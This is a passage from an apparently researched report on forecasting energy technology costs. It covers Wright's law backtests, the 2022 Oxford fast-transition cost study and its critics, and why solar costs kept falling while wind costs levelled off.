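| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 2.4 |

In the backtests, errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that each year's shock tends to resemble the previous year's, so shocks cancel out less often. Allowing for it raises the error in the ten-year example from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.1. Costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast at long horizons. This bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and few technologies had records long enough to test longer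 ones.

Technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs, so the most promising ones tend to be the hardest to forecast. Even so, a large difference in drift eventually outweighs the noise. In one of Farmer and Lafond's examples, solar panels compete with a technology that costs a third as much but isn't getting cheaper. With a drift of 0.10 a year, solar has an even chance of being cheaper after 11 years.

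Farmer and Lafond also made a forecast that can now be checked. They expected the price of solar panels to keep falling by about 10% a year from 0.82 dollars per watt in 2013, which implies about 0.30 dollars in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual 2023 price at 0.26 dollars. Because their figure is in 2020 dollars, the real gap is somewhat wider, and the forecast was roughly 30% too high. That is well within the expected error of about a factor of two. This is only one technology over ten years, but Farmer and Lafond published the forecast before most of that decade had passed.

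Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar deployment did much worse. They calculated that if solar power kept growing as it had in the past, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 it supplied a little over 8% of the world's electricity, and so a much smaller share of all energy. They gave no error range for the 20% figure and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. The good record of cost forecasts therefore does not extend to the production forecasts that Wright's law requires.

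### Expert judgement against models

The usual alternative to extrapolation is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists what a technology will cost in a given year and how uncertain they are. Specialists may know about a new factory or laboratory result that is not yet in the data, but they may also share the same assumptions or have an interest in the answer. Experts have sometimes been too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

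*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts with those of four models based on Wright's or Moore's law. It checked forecasts for six energy technologies from various past years against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, partly because the experts were overconfident and generally gave narrower ranges. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study.

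The sample is only six technologies, and they are not independent, because the same energy policies and fuel prices affect several of them. The forecasts also extended no more than ten years ahead. Meng and colleagues do not conclude that models are better than experts in general, and experts may be the only source of forecasts for a technology with no cost record.

For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts from both methods were too high. Optimists can fairly cite this as evidence that clean energy has improved faster than its own history implied. But Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, whether the faster improvement continues depends on whether those forces last. The result also differs from Farmer and Lafond's finding that long-range extrapolations were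 slightly too optimistic across all kinds of technologies. Energy costs may have fallen unusually fast in the 2010s.

In a newer method, experts rate how complex a technology is and how much builders must customise it for each site, and researchers then assign it a learning rate from older technologies with similar ratings. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a check of this method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, in which the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. All three were already well known to be getting cheaper, so a harder test would use a technology whose costs are still unknown when the experts rate it.

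### Which technologies and which years

The backtests may make extrapolation look more reliable than it is because of the technologies they include. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, which excludes products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published studies of experience curves, and researchers have more reason to publish a cost curve that slopes down. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that using these studies probably creates a strong bias.

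Another problem is that Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, cane sugar and gas-fired power plants, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the middle of one of those records could not have known how it would end. By excluding them, Farmer and Lafond removed some of the cases in which a promising decline might have stopped or reversed.

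They report that their results stayed much the same when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random. This check shows that no small group of technologies drives the results, but it cannot correct for cases that were never in the sample. The objection is weaker for solar panels, which have been getting cheaper for decades, than for a new technology whose costs have fallen for only a few years. Even for solar, the risk of a lasting break in the trend is probably larger than the error formula implies.

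A forecast also depends on which years the forecaster uses to estimate the trend. In Farmer and Lafond's method, the estimated trend depends only on the first and last costs in the period. With yearly noise of 0.15, the standard error of the trend is about 7 percentage points with five years of data and just under 3 points with 33 years. For a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year, five years of data are therefore compatible with either almost no progress or very fast progress.

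In the backtests, errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond extended the record from 4 years to 16, as one would expect if each technology's rate of decline is fairly stable. If rates had often changed, older data would have made the forecasts less accurate. But even estimates based on long records can differ. Farmer and Lafond estimate a decline of 0.10 a year for solar panels, while Lafond and colleagues, with a longer record, estimate 0.12. After 25 years, the slower rate gives a price about 1.7 times as high as the faster one.

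Forecasters also have to decide what counts as one technology. They can combine all countries and designs in a single curve or give each its own. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water, and finds that reasonable choices of this kind lead to materially different forecasts even with the same learning rate.

### Whether deployment lowers costs

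Governments that subsidise solar panels or batteries to make them cheaper need to know whether production causes costs to fall. The backtests cannot show this, because Wright's law would forecast well even if costs fell for some other reason while production happened to grow.

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that the usual data do not allow analysts to separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway. Suppose that better materials and general scientific progress lower a technology's cost by h a year, however much of it anyone makes. If cumulative production grows at a rate r, the total yearly decline is h + αr. An analyst who leaves out h will attribute the whole decline to production and estimate α as

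α + h/r

This estimate is too high whenever h is above zero. For solar panels, the usual estimate of α is 0.38. If half of the yearly decline would have happened anyway, the true value is 0.19, and the learning rate is 12% instead of 23%. A model that chooses the cheapest mix of technologies will then favour those whose learning rates are most overestimated.

Milk is an extreme example. In Lafond and colleagues' data it has an α of 2.59, which means that costs fall by 83% with every doubling of cumulative production. Nobody would expect dairy farmers to cut costs that much just by producing more milk. Their productivity, which stands in for cost in the data, improved by about 2% a year, while cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year and would take about a century to double. The learning rate is so high because a moderate rate of progress is divided by a very low rate of growth. Lafond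 and colleagues also had to estimate milk production from before the record began, and they say that this correction raises α further.

The obvious remedy is to estimate both effects at once, as Nordhaus's combined rule does, but that rule forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. They take its failure as a sign of how hard it is to separate learning from other causes. That interpretation supports Nordhaus's criticism, even though the failure counts against his rule.

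Causation can also run the other way. People buy more panels when panels become cheaper, so costs and production would move together even if manufacturers learned nothing from making more. Lafond and colleagues concede that researchers have established the correlation but not the cause. They also cite Christopher Magee and colleagues, who found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by the number of patents, did not grow exponentially. This matters little for a forecast in which growth continues as before, but a great deal for predicting what would happen if a government doubled or cancelled its orders.

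To answer that question, researchers need a case in which demand changed for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered more because of the war, not because weapons had become cheaper, which largely rules out reverse causation. Production also rose and then fell, according to a seminar summary from INET Oxford, where Lafond and Farmer work. Time, annual production and cumulative production therefore did not all move together as they do in most peacetime data, so the three researchers could estimate their effects separately.

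A study of wartime factories found that production experience and the passage of time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. This is good evidence both that higher demand can lower costs and that Wright's law on its own overstates the effect of production. Wartime factories are an imperfect guide to solar power because the government was also spending heavily on research and new machinery, so some of the fall in costs attributed to time may have been a result of the war effort. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite the study as one reason why the choice between Wright's law and a time-based law remains open.

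If the even split also held for solar panels, half of the old yearly decline in cost would continue regardless of how many were made, and the other half would depend on cumulative production. In the earlier example, in which the world installs 600 GW a year for 20 years, panels would become about 78% cheaper, compared with 46% under Wright's law and 91% under Moore's. The plateau in installations would slow the fall in costs but would not stop it.

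## The 2022 Oxford forecast that a fast transition saves money

The backtests cover one technology at a time, but a government deciding how fast to decarbonise wants to know the cost of the whole energy system, including grids, storage and fuel for ships. Economists have usually estimated that decarbonising costs extra. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, estimated that a better than two-thirds chance of keeping warming below 2°C would cost 1.3 to 2.7% of world economic output in 2050. By contrast, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 would probably be cheaper than keeping them, even if climate change did no damage.

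### From cost curves to the cost of an energy system

The calculation separates fossil fuels, whose prices have no long-run trend, from technologies that are getting cheaper. Fuel prices have stayed flat because companies get better at extraction but also use up the easiest deposits.

For the improving group, Way and colleagues used Wright's law with random yearly shocks. They estimated each technology's learning rate and the typical size of its shocks from past data, and started from its 2020 cost.

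| Technology | Cost in 2020 | Learning rate | Typical yearly shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 57 dollars per MWh | 19.8% | 11% |
| Wind power | 41 dollars per MWh | 12.6% | 7% |
| Grid batteries | 310 dollars per kWh of storage | 25.3% | 10% |
| Electrolysers | 1,313 dollars per kW | 8.6% | 20% |

Wright's law predicts costs from production, so each forecast is a range of costs for a given path of deployment. If deployment is fast, solar electricity is forecast to have a 95% chance of costing between roughly 2 and 40 dollars per MWh in 2050.

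For oil, coal and gas, the researchers used an equation in which prices jump about but drift back towards a long-run average:

log price this year = log price last year + b × (long-run average − log price last year) + shock

For oil, b is about 0.19, so about a fifth of any gap between the price and its long-run average closes each year. That average is about 52 dollars a barrel. The forecast for 2050 ranges from 20 to 110 dollars.

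The forecast covers three scenarios. In the Fast Transition, solar, wind and batteries keep growing at close to their past rates for about a decade, and fossil fuels disappear by around 2050. In the Slow Transition, growth slows immediately and fossil fuels last until about 2070. In No Transition, the energy system keeps roughly its present mix for decades.

All three scenarios supply the same amount of useful energy, which grows by 2% a year. Useful energy is the heat, light and motion that people get after conversion losses. A petrol engine converts about 25% of its fuel energy into motion and an electric car converts about 80% of its electricity, so a fast transition can deliver the same services with much less total energy.

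The cost of each scenario is the sum of 14 components, including fuels, seven kinds of power station, two kinds of battery, electrolysers and the electricity network. The researchers lacked a long enough record of grid costs to forecast them, so they assumed these costs would not fall. They ran the calculation 100,000 times. In each run, they drew at random a learning rate for each improving technology and a shock for every year, then added up the yearly costs to 2070.

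### The size of the saving

Economists discount future costs to compare them with present ones. The economist Nicholas Stern recommended a discount rate of 1.4% in his 2007 review of climate policy. At that rate, a dollar spent 30 years from now counts as 66 cents today, compared with 23 cents at a rate of 5%. The table gives the average cost of each scenario up to 2070, in trillions of 2020 dollars.

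| Discount rate | Fast Transition | Slow Transition | No Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 195 | 202 | 207 |
| 5% | 88 | 92 | 94 |

The Fast Transition saves about 12 trillion dollars at the lower discount rate and around 5 trillion at the higher one. It has roughly an 80% chance of being cheaper than No Transition, whatever the discount rate. The Slow Transition saves less because the world keeps paying for fossil fuels for decades and benefits from cheap solar power later.

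The expected saving of $12 trillion is modest, at about 6% of what the world would spend on energy in No Transition. The result is strong evidence against the idea that decarbonising must be ruinously expensive, but weaker evidence of a large gain. Oxford University's *Decarbonising the energy system by 2050 could save trillions* (2022), the press release for the study, puts the expected saving at "at least $12 trillion", but that figure is the average at one low discount rate, and there is a one-in-five chance of no saving.

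Way and colleagues have some grounds for calling their estimates cautious. They left out heat pumps and better insulation, which would reduce the cost of a fast transition. Their averages include some runs in which solar power or hydrogen stays very expensive and people keep buying it, though in practice they would switch to something cheaper. They also counted no benefit from a cooler climate. Adding a charge of 30 to 300 dollars per tonne of CO2, rising by 3% a year, raises the saving at a 5% discount rate to between 31 and 255 trillion dollars.

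The result holds if energy use grows by 1% or 3% a year instead of 2%, but it is more sensitive to fossil fuel prices. The main calculation uses oil prices since 1973 and gas prices since 1985. When the researchers used oil prices since 1861 and gas prices since 1922, the long-run price of oil fell to about 30 dollars a barrel. No Transition then had the lowest average cost for some discount rates and time horizons, though the Fast Transition still had the lower median cost. Such low prices date from a time when the world used about a hundredth as much oil and gas, so they are hard to reconcile with a scenario in which fossil fuel use keeps growing.

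### Past errors of energy-economy models

The IPCC's cost estimates come from integrated assessment models, which are computer models of energy, the economy and the climate. Way and colleagues argue that these models made decarbonisation look expensive partly because modellers expected solar and wind power to stay expensive.

The Oxford paper's best evidence comes from the AMPERE model comparison project, in which nine modelling teams produced 2,905 projections of the investment cost of solar power between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, solar systems became about 80% cheaper, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

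Modellers can argue, as the IEA does, that projections are not forecasts and that governments supported solar power more than the scenarios assumed. To allow for this, the Oxford researchers also looked at scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, but the projected costs in those were too high as well. A forecast published in 2010 using plain Wright's law came far closer to the 2020 cost than any projection from the models or the IEA at the time.

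Many of the models already contained Wright's law, but modellers had added limits to it. The most important was the floor cost, a level below which a technology's cost could not fall. The reason was practical: in a model that searches for the cheapest energy system, strong learning can produce a solution in which solar power expands faster than anyone could build it. But solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and modellers lowered the floors in later versions with little explanation. Way and colleagues found no hard evidence for the values in the studies they checked, and one modelling team described its floors as its own expert judgement.

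Floor costs and growth limits can only make clean technologies look more expensive or slower to spread, so errors in them do not cancel out. The same upward bias in solar costs appears in the scenario database for the IPCC's 2022 report. This is convincing evidence that models overestimated solar costs, and a good reason to distrust older estimates of decarbonisation costs. It does not show how large the error in total cost was, because the total also depends on grids, industrial fuels and fossil fuel prices, and the models did better on mature technologies.

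### A forecast of costs, not of deployment

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens, such as "If the world builds this many solar panels, their electricity will cost about 10 dollars per MWh." To make an unconditional forecast, such as "Solar electricity will cost about 10 dollars per MWh in 2050," a forecaster must also predict how many panels the world will build.

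Way and colleagues make only conditional forecasts. They write that "it is the costs that are forecast, not the rates of deployment", and that the Fast Transition is not inevitable "or even necessarily likely". The 80% figure is the chance that the fast path would cost less than the fossil one, regardless of how likely the world is to take the fast path.

The assumptions about deployment are demanding. Solar generation initially grows by 28% a year, slower than its average of 44% over the previous 30 years but from a much larger base. Electrolyser capacity grows by about 60% a year for two decades, or roughly 12,000-fold in total. Growth in these technologies slows to 2% a year once they dominate the energy system.

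The cheapest path for the world may not be the one people choose, because the saving is a total over 50 years that no single investor or government receives. Countries that install solar panels early pay higher prices and help make panels cheaper for everyone, including countries that wait. Owners of coal mines and gas fields lose money on the fast path and have reason to resist it. Way and colleagues expect that governments will need to require or subsidise clean energy for about another decade, and to discourage fossil fuels after that. They also warn that the low costs may not arrive if growth stalls.

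Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, tries to forecast deployment itself. This Oxford doctoral thesis, which two members of the 2022 team helped to supervise, compares the past spread of technologies with the IPCC's scenarios. It puts the median date for net-zero emissions at 2068 and the chance of reaching net zero before 2050 at 10%. The two studies are compatible, since the 2022 paper estimates what a fast transition would cost and the thesis estimates how likely it is. But if the thesis is roughly right, the Slow Transition is closer to what will happen, and the expected saving at a 1.4% discount rate is about 5 trillion dollars instead of 12.

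So far, solar power has kept up with the Fast Transition scenario. The scenario's growth rate of 28% a year implies a 2.1-fold increase in output between 2022 and 2025, and actual output also more than doubled. But growth at that rate means a larger increase each year. In 2026, the scenario requires output to rise by about 800 TWh, while the IEA expects a rise of about 600 TWh. If output rose by 600 TWh a year from the scenario's 2025 level, it would reach about 5,900 TWh in 2030, compared with 9,800 TWh at 28% annual growth.

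### Criticisms and replies

The researchers measure the cost of electricity by its levelised cost (LCOE), which leaves out the value of having power when people need it. The Clean Air Task Force (CATF, 2025), an American environmental group, argues that planners should not rely on LCOE alone. In its view, low-carbon plants that can run at any hour make decarbonisation cheaper despite their higher LCOE, because they reduce the need for other infrastructure.

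Way and colleagues reply that they add the missing costs separately. The Fast Transition includes batteries that can hold 30% of an average day's generation, and enough hydrogen-based fuel to back up the world's power grids for a month each year. Its electricity networks cost 670 billion dollars in 2050, compared with 530 billion in No Transition, but its whole energy system costs less that year, at 5.9 trillion dollars compared with 6.3 trillion.

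The Oxford researchers' reply addresses the charge that they ignored grids and storage, but not the claim that a different mix would be cheaper. They tested a scenario in which nuclear power is the main replacement for fossil fuels, and it cost about 25 trillion dollars more than No Transition at a 1.4% discount rate. But CATF's argument would also support a mainly solar and wind system with some nuclear or geothermal power, and they did not search for the cheapest mix.

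Vatankhah Ghadim et al. (2025) argue in *Are we too pessimistic* that studies often exaggerate the cost of fitting renewables into the grid, partly because their models have too little detail about places and times and omit remedies such as shifting demand. The Breakthrough Institute's *What the 100% Renewables Literature Gets Wrong* argues instead that simple models cannot serve as a basis for national power planning. That criticism applies to the Oxford study, which leaves detailed power system planning to other models, but it matters less for a rough estimate of the total cost worldwide.

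Using global average costs is a separate problem, because sunshine, wind and interest rates differ so much between countries. Way and colleagues answer that falling costs soon outweigh these differences. In 2019, solar power in some of the most expensive places cost 190 dollars per MWh, about the same as in some of the cheapest places in 2010. They project that by 2033, solar power in the expensive places will be cheaper than the cheapest coal power anywhere. Their case for wind is weaker, because in places with poor wind it may not become cheaper than the cheapest gas power before 2070. They concede that keeping some coal and gas in such regions could cost less than the Fast Transition.

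Financing costs are harder to dismiss. The researchers fitted their curves to the LCOE, which fell partly because interest rates did. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that recovery factors fell by about 1% a year, which explains only about a tenth of solar power's cost decline of about 10% a year. For wind, the learning rate in the table and past growth of 23% a year imply that costs fell by about 4% a year, so financing could explain a quarter of the decline. Way and colleagues say that their error ranges reflect past changes in interest rates. But because rates mostly fell in the past, the central forecast also includes a further fall, although that trend ended in 2022.

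The Fast Transition relies on hydrogen and fuels made from it for steelmaking, shipping and aviation. Pipelines and storage for hydrogen cost two to three times as much per unit of energy as those for oil and gas. The researchers assume this extra cost cancels out, because most of the economy would run on electricity and need only a third to a half as much fuel. The forecast is weakest for hydrogen because electrolysers have a short and erratic cost record. The simulated energy bill also rises again in the late 2030s as these fuels replace oil and gas in industry. The study leaves out the fossil fuels that go into plastics, and emissions from farming and from the chemical reactions in cement making.

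Some economists doubt that learning curves can support such a large calculation. Gambhir (2021) notes that people who use them usually add that deployment alone does not make a technology cheaper. Way and colleagues repeated their calculation with Moore's law, which leaves out production, and the fast path saved even more. The case for speed therefore depends on costs continuing to fall, whether or not deployment is the cause. Nobody can fully explain why costs fall for some technologies and not for others, and J. Doyne Farmer, one of the four researchers, could only speculate when the journalist David Roberts asked him.

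The last objection is that owners would have to scrap power plants, vehicles and other equipment early. One estimate puts the loss from meeting the 1.5°C target at 5 to 17 trillion dollars, which could cancel the whole saving. Way and colleagues think this is too high, partly because it includes plants that developers have planned but may never build. They also argue that clean technologies could replace most of the system in 20 years without early closures, because 2 to 4% of existing equipment, which lasts 25 to 50 years, wears out each year, while demand grows by 2% a year.

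That works only if equipment wears out quickly. If 4% of the original stock retires each year, new equipment makes up 87% of the system after 20 years, but if only 2% retires, the share is 60%. Some owners would probably lose money on the fast path. Their losses do not necessarily make the fast path more expensive for the world, since the money for an existing coal plant has already been spent in every scenario, but they do give the owners a reason to oppose it.

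### Costs since 2020

The parameters in the first table give a central cost estimate for any later year. By 2020 the world had generated 3,683 TWh of solar electricity in total. With growth of 28% a year, that total would be 3.5 times as large by the end of 2025. The cost of solar electricity would then fall from 57 to about 38 dollars per MWh, in 2020 prices, with a 95% range from about 22 to 67 dollars. That range includes the starting cost, so five years without any progress would not refute the forecast.

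Solar costs were rising when the study came out because manufacturers were short of key materials. Optimists and pessimists can both read too much into such episodes. The forecast implies that costs fall by an average of about 8% a year, with a typical deviation from that average of 11%, so they should rise in about one year in four. The shortages ended, and by 2023 panels were cheaper than Farmer and Lafond had forecast. Higher interest rates may affect costs for longer.

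Anyone who compares the forecast with prices in 2025 or 2026 also has to use the same kind of data as the study. For 2020, BloombergNEF put the cost of solar electricity at 49 dollars per MWh for fixed panels and 40 for panels that track the sun, well below the study's 57. The gap between 57 and 40 is nearly as large as the fall the study forecasts for the following five years. A quoted price of 40 dollars today could therefore seem to confirm the forecast even if costs had not changed since 2020.

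Using more recent data, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar power will cost 12 to 15 dollars per MWh in 2050. The middle of the 2022 study's range is about 9 dollars, if the range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Events after 2020 don't fully explain the difference, because the methods also differ. The newer forecast is well inside the 2022 range, and the increase of 3 to 6 dollars is small compared with the 50 to 60 dollars per MWh that the 2022 study gives for gas and coal power.

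## Why solar costs kept falling while wind costs slowed

In 1980 a kilowatt of solar power cost more than ten times as much to build as a kilowatt of wind power. By 2022 solar was cheaper on average. Way and colleagues forecast the cost of each with a single learning curve, which works well if all the parts of the cost fall at similar rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that they do for solar farms but not for wind farms.

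They collected about 20,000 data points on national costs, capacity and output, covering more than 60 countries for each technology. They studied each part of the levelised cost (LCOE) separately. They split the building cost into the main equipment (solar panels, also called modules, or wind turbines) and the balance-of-system cost, which is everything else, such as foundations, cables, labour, permits and the grid connection.

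| Component | Yearly fall in cost | Typical cost in 2023 (2020 dollars per kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | about 12% | 260 |
| Solar balance of system | about 12% | 300–900 |
| Wind turbines | about 4% | 400–900 |
| Wind balance of system | none | 200–1,500 |

Developers rarely publish balance-of-system costs, so Baumgärtner and Farmer estimated them by subtracting the price of the equipment from the total cost. Wind developers buy turbines a year or two before a wind farm opens, so they used the turbine price from about 18 months before opening. They repeated the calculation with gaps of zero to three years, and wind's balance-of-system cost still showed no clear decline.

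In the regressions, solar's balance-of-system cost fell by about 22% with each doubling of global solar capacity. The equivalent figure for wind was less than 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Costs in different countries tend to move together, so the size of the data set makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 42 national records of solar balance-of-system costs contain only about as much information as five independent records, and the 59 wind records contain about as much as 17.

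### How a constant part slows the total

Suppose a wind farm costs $1,000 per kW, with $600 for the turbine and $400 for everything else. The turbine gets 4% cheaper every year and the other costs stay the same.

| Years from now | Turbine (dollars per kW) | Everything else | Total | Yearly fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 399 | 400 | 799 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 216 | 400 | 616 | 1.4% |
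| 50 | 78 | 400 | 478 | 0.7% |

Turbine makers keep improving at the same rate, but the total cost falls more and more slowly because the turbine becomes a smaller part of it. The total can never drop below 400 dollars. A forecaster who assumed the initial decline of 2.4% a year would continue would predict 545 dollars after 25 years, which is 12% too low, and 297 dollars after 50 years, 38% too low.

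By the same logic, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that onshore wind power will cost about 43 dollars per MWh in 2050 and eventually level off near 35. They forecast about 8 dollars per MWh in 2050 for solar power, whose cost has no constant part. These figures are in 2020 dollars and assume that average financing conditions and output per kW don't change.

If costs depend on production, the 8-dollar forecast requires solar deployment to keep growing by 30% a year until 2050, which is impossible. The Wright's law forecast of 12 to 15 dollars is more realistic. At that price, solar power would still cost about a third as much as wind power.

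The wind floor is based on almost three decades of flat costs, whereas the floors that earlier modellers imposed on solar costs, which solar later fell below, were based largely on judgement. The wind floor is still an extrapolation, and its exact level is uncertain. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the constant part at roughly 450 dollars per kW. In the average country in 2022, payments to investors and running costs came to 12% of the building cost each year, and each kW of wind capacity produced 2.1 MWh. At those values the floor would be 26 dollars per MWh. For the floor to be 35 dollars, those yearly costs would have to be about 16% of the building cost.

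### What made panels and turbines cheaper

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik studied why solar module costs fell between 1980 and 2012. The largest single cause was higher efficiency, which lets a panel of the same size produce more power and accounted for almost a quarter of the fall. They credit public and private research with the largest role overall, and find that economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001.

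More efficient panels probably lowered the cost of the rest of the solar farm too, since builders need fewer panels, frames and cables for each kW. Baumgärtner and Farmer point out that panels have also stayed about the same size, so installers can repeat a standard job on ever larger sites. Robots can now do some of this work, and they cut installation costs by 30% at the Culcairn solar farm in Australia, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the yearly cost survey of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA).

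But the latest fall in module prices, of about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, happened mainly because Chinese companies had built too many factories and were selling panels close to or below cost. Companies cannot sell at a loss indefinitely, and module prices rose by 5 to 14% in early 2026. In April, China also ended a tax rebate on exported panels. A price trend that includes the 2022 to 2024 fall may therefore overstate how fast manufacturers are learning to make panels more cheaply.

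Turbines became cheaper per kW partly because manufacturers made them bigger. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that bigger turbines are also harder to install, and that this added difficulty has cancelled out what builders learned from experience. They do not test this explanation, and some of IRENA's figures fit it poorly. Of the countries IRENA compares, China installs the largest onshore turbines, averaging 7 megawatts with rotors 200 metres across, but it has the lowest building costs, at 789 dollars per kW in 2025. In Germany, where building costs are more than twice as high, the recent cost increases came largely from planning and grid connections. If permits and grid queues are a large part of the problem, governments could lower the cost floor without any change in turbines.

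### Whether wind is already below its floor

Dardour and colleagues put the average cost of electricity from new onshore wind farms at 33 dollars per MWh in 2025, below both the 35-dollar floor and their 44-dollar figure for solar. Adjusting for inflation widens the gap, because 33 dollars in 2025 was worth about 27 dollars in 2020 money.

Much of the gap comes from China, which built three quarters of the world's new onshore wind capacity in 2025 at an average cost of 27 dollars per MWh. The average outside China was 51 dollars. The global average building cost fell by 40% between 2020 and 2025, from about 1,630 to 976 dollars per kW, but in 2025 building costs fell by 10% in China and rose by 3 to 7% in India, the United States and Germany.

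After 2021, pandemic disruptions raised turbine prices in most of the world, while fierce competition lowered them in China. One index of prices outside China rose another 14% between 2024 and 2025, as manufacturers tried to recover from thin or negative profits. The long-run decline of 4% a year therefore poorly describes what most Western buyers have recently paid.

The two studies also measure output differently. IRENA relies largely on developers' estimates, which put new wind farms at 36% of their maximum output in 2025. Baumgärtner and Farmer use the electricity that countries actually generated, which is about 24% of the maximum in the average country. At 24%, the 33-dollar electricity would cost about 50 dollars, or roughly 40 in 2020 dollars, which is above the floor. This correction is probably too large, because the national figures include old turbines and the average gives windy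 and calm countries equal weight.

The forecast depends on which measure is right. By IRENA's count, the average output of new wind farms rose from 27 to 36% of the maximum between 2010 and 2025, helped by longer blades and taller towers. If that continued, each dollar spent on foundations and cables would buy more electricity, and the cost floor would fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer think the apparent rise comes from developers' optimism and from new countries entering the data. They found no statistically significant trend in actual output. Chance alone would produce a trend as strong as the one in their wind data about 16% of the time, which is too often to establish a rise but doesn't rule one out.

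IRENA also expects wind costs to fall more slowly than solar costs. It projects that the cost of building onshore wind farms will fall by 19% between 2025 and 2035, to 792 dollars per kW, and that of solar farms by 47%, to 351 dollars. But most of the solar decline comes before 2030. After that, the cost of building solar farms falls by only about 3% a year, much more slowly than on Baumgärtner and Farmer's curve. This slowdown is partly an assumption, because IRENA treats Chinese costs as a lower limit that declines slowly.

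### Offshore wind

Baumgärtner and Farmer cover only onshore wind. Offshore, the turbine makes up an even smaller share of the cost, about 38%, and developers also pay for seabed foundations, undersea cables and specialised ships. Many of them struggled after 2021 as interest rates and equipment prices rose. In 2023 the Swedish company Vattenfall stopped work on its Norfolk Boreas project off England, citing cost increases of up to 40%. Later that year the Danish company Ørsted cancelled two large projects off New Jersey.

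Dardour and colleagues report that the cost of building offshore wind farms in Europe rose by 20% in 2025, to 4,179 dollars per kW, and that auctions failed in Denmark, Germany and France. The Norwegian company Equinor withdrew from a 750 MW floating wind farm planned in South Korea. In the United States, the federal government withdrew areas of seabed from leasing in 2025. Britain responded to the higher costs by lengthening its support contracts from 15 to 20 years. In early 2026 it awarded contracts for projects with fixed foundations at about 120 dollars per MWh.

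Most of this does not show up in the world average for offshore wind, which fell slightly to 78 dollars per MWh in 2025, because China built 78% of the new capacity and produces offshore wind power for about 49 dollars per MWh. The long-term trend is also better than the recent news suggests. Since 2010 the average cost of building offshore wind has fallen by 48%, even though the average turbine has grown from 3.1 to 10.3 MW.

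### Why costs differ between countries

Solar and onshore wind electricity each cost about ten times as much in the most expensive countries as in the cheapest. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculated how much each factor contributes to this variation. Because the factors multiply together, the researchers took logarithms to turn the product into a sum, then divided the variance among the factors. The table gives the results for 2022.

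| Source of the difference | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Output per kW (mostly sunshine or wind) | 50% | 27% |
| Building cost | 25% | 32% |
| Financing and running costs | 25% | 41% |

More sun can offset higher construction costs. In 2025 a solar farm cost 850 dollars per kW to build in Germany and 1,180 in the United States, where import tariffs raised prices. Yet the electricity cost about the same, at 65 dollars per MWh in Germany and 62 in the United States, largely because Germany gets less sun.

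Balance-of-system costs tend to converge across countries. For solar, a country that is more expensive than average closes about 15% of the gap each year, so half of it disappears in a little over four years. Baumgärtner and Farmer think builders learn from experience in other countries, because a model in which each country learns only from its own installations wrongly implies that national costs will drift apart. But convergence is only an average tendency. In 2025, solar building costs rose by 9% in the United States and fell by 12% in China.

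Differences in sunshine between countries will not shrink, and differences in financing costs may not either. Dardour and colleagues estimate that the cost of capital, after inflation, ranges from about 3% a year in countries such as the United States and Australia to more than 10% in the riskiest economies. National conditions such as interest rates and the risk of government default explain 56% of the variation in their model, and the choice of technology explains 24%. These are model estimates, not actual loan terms, but they suggest that cheaper panels alone will not make solar power cheap in many poor countries.

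Higher financing costs can also cancel out the savings from cheaper equipment within a year. In 2025 the average cost of building a solar farm fell by 6% worldwide, but the cost of solar electricity stayed at 44 dollars per MWh. In China the cost of solar electricity rose by 7% even though building costs fell. Investors there required higher returns because the end of guaranteed prices had made projects riskier.

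Building costs for both solar and onshore wind fell by more than 10% in 2024, but the cost of the electricity they produced rose by 0.6% for solar and 3% for onshore wind, according to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025). The rise was much larger in the United States, where solar electricity went from $59 to $70 per MWh. PV Tech's *IRENA* attributes the American increase to slow permits, delayed grid connections and higher balance-of-system costs. In 2025 the American figure fell to $62, despite the higher building costs, because financing became cheaper.

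### Scenarios that start from old prices

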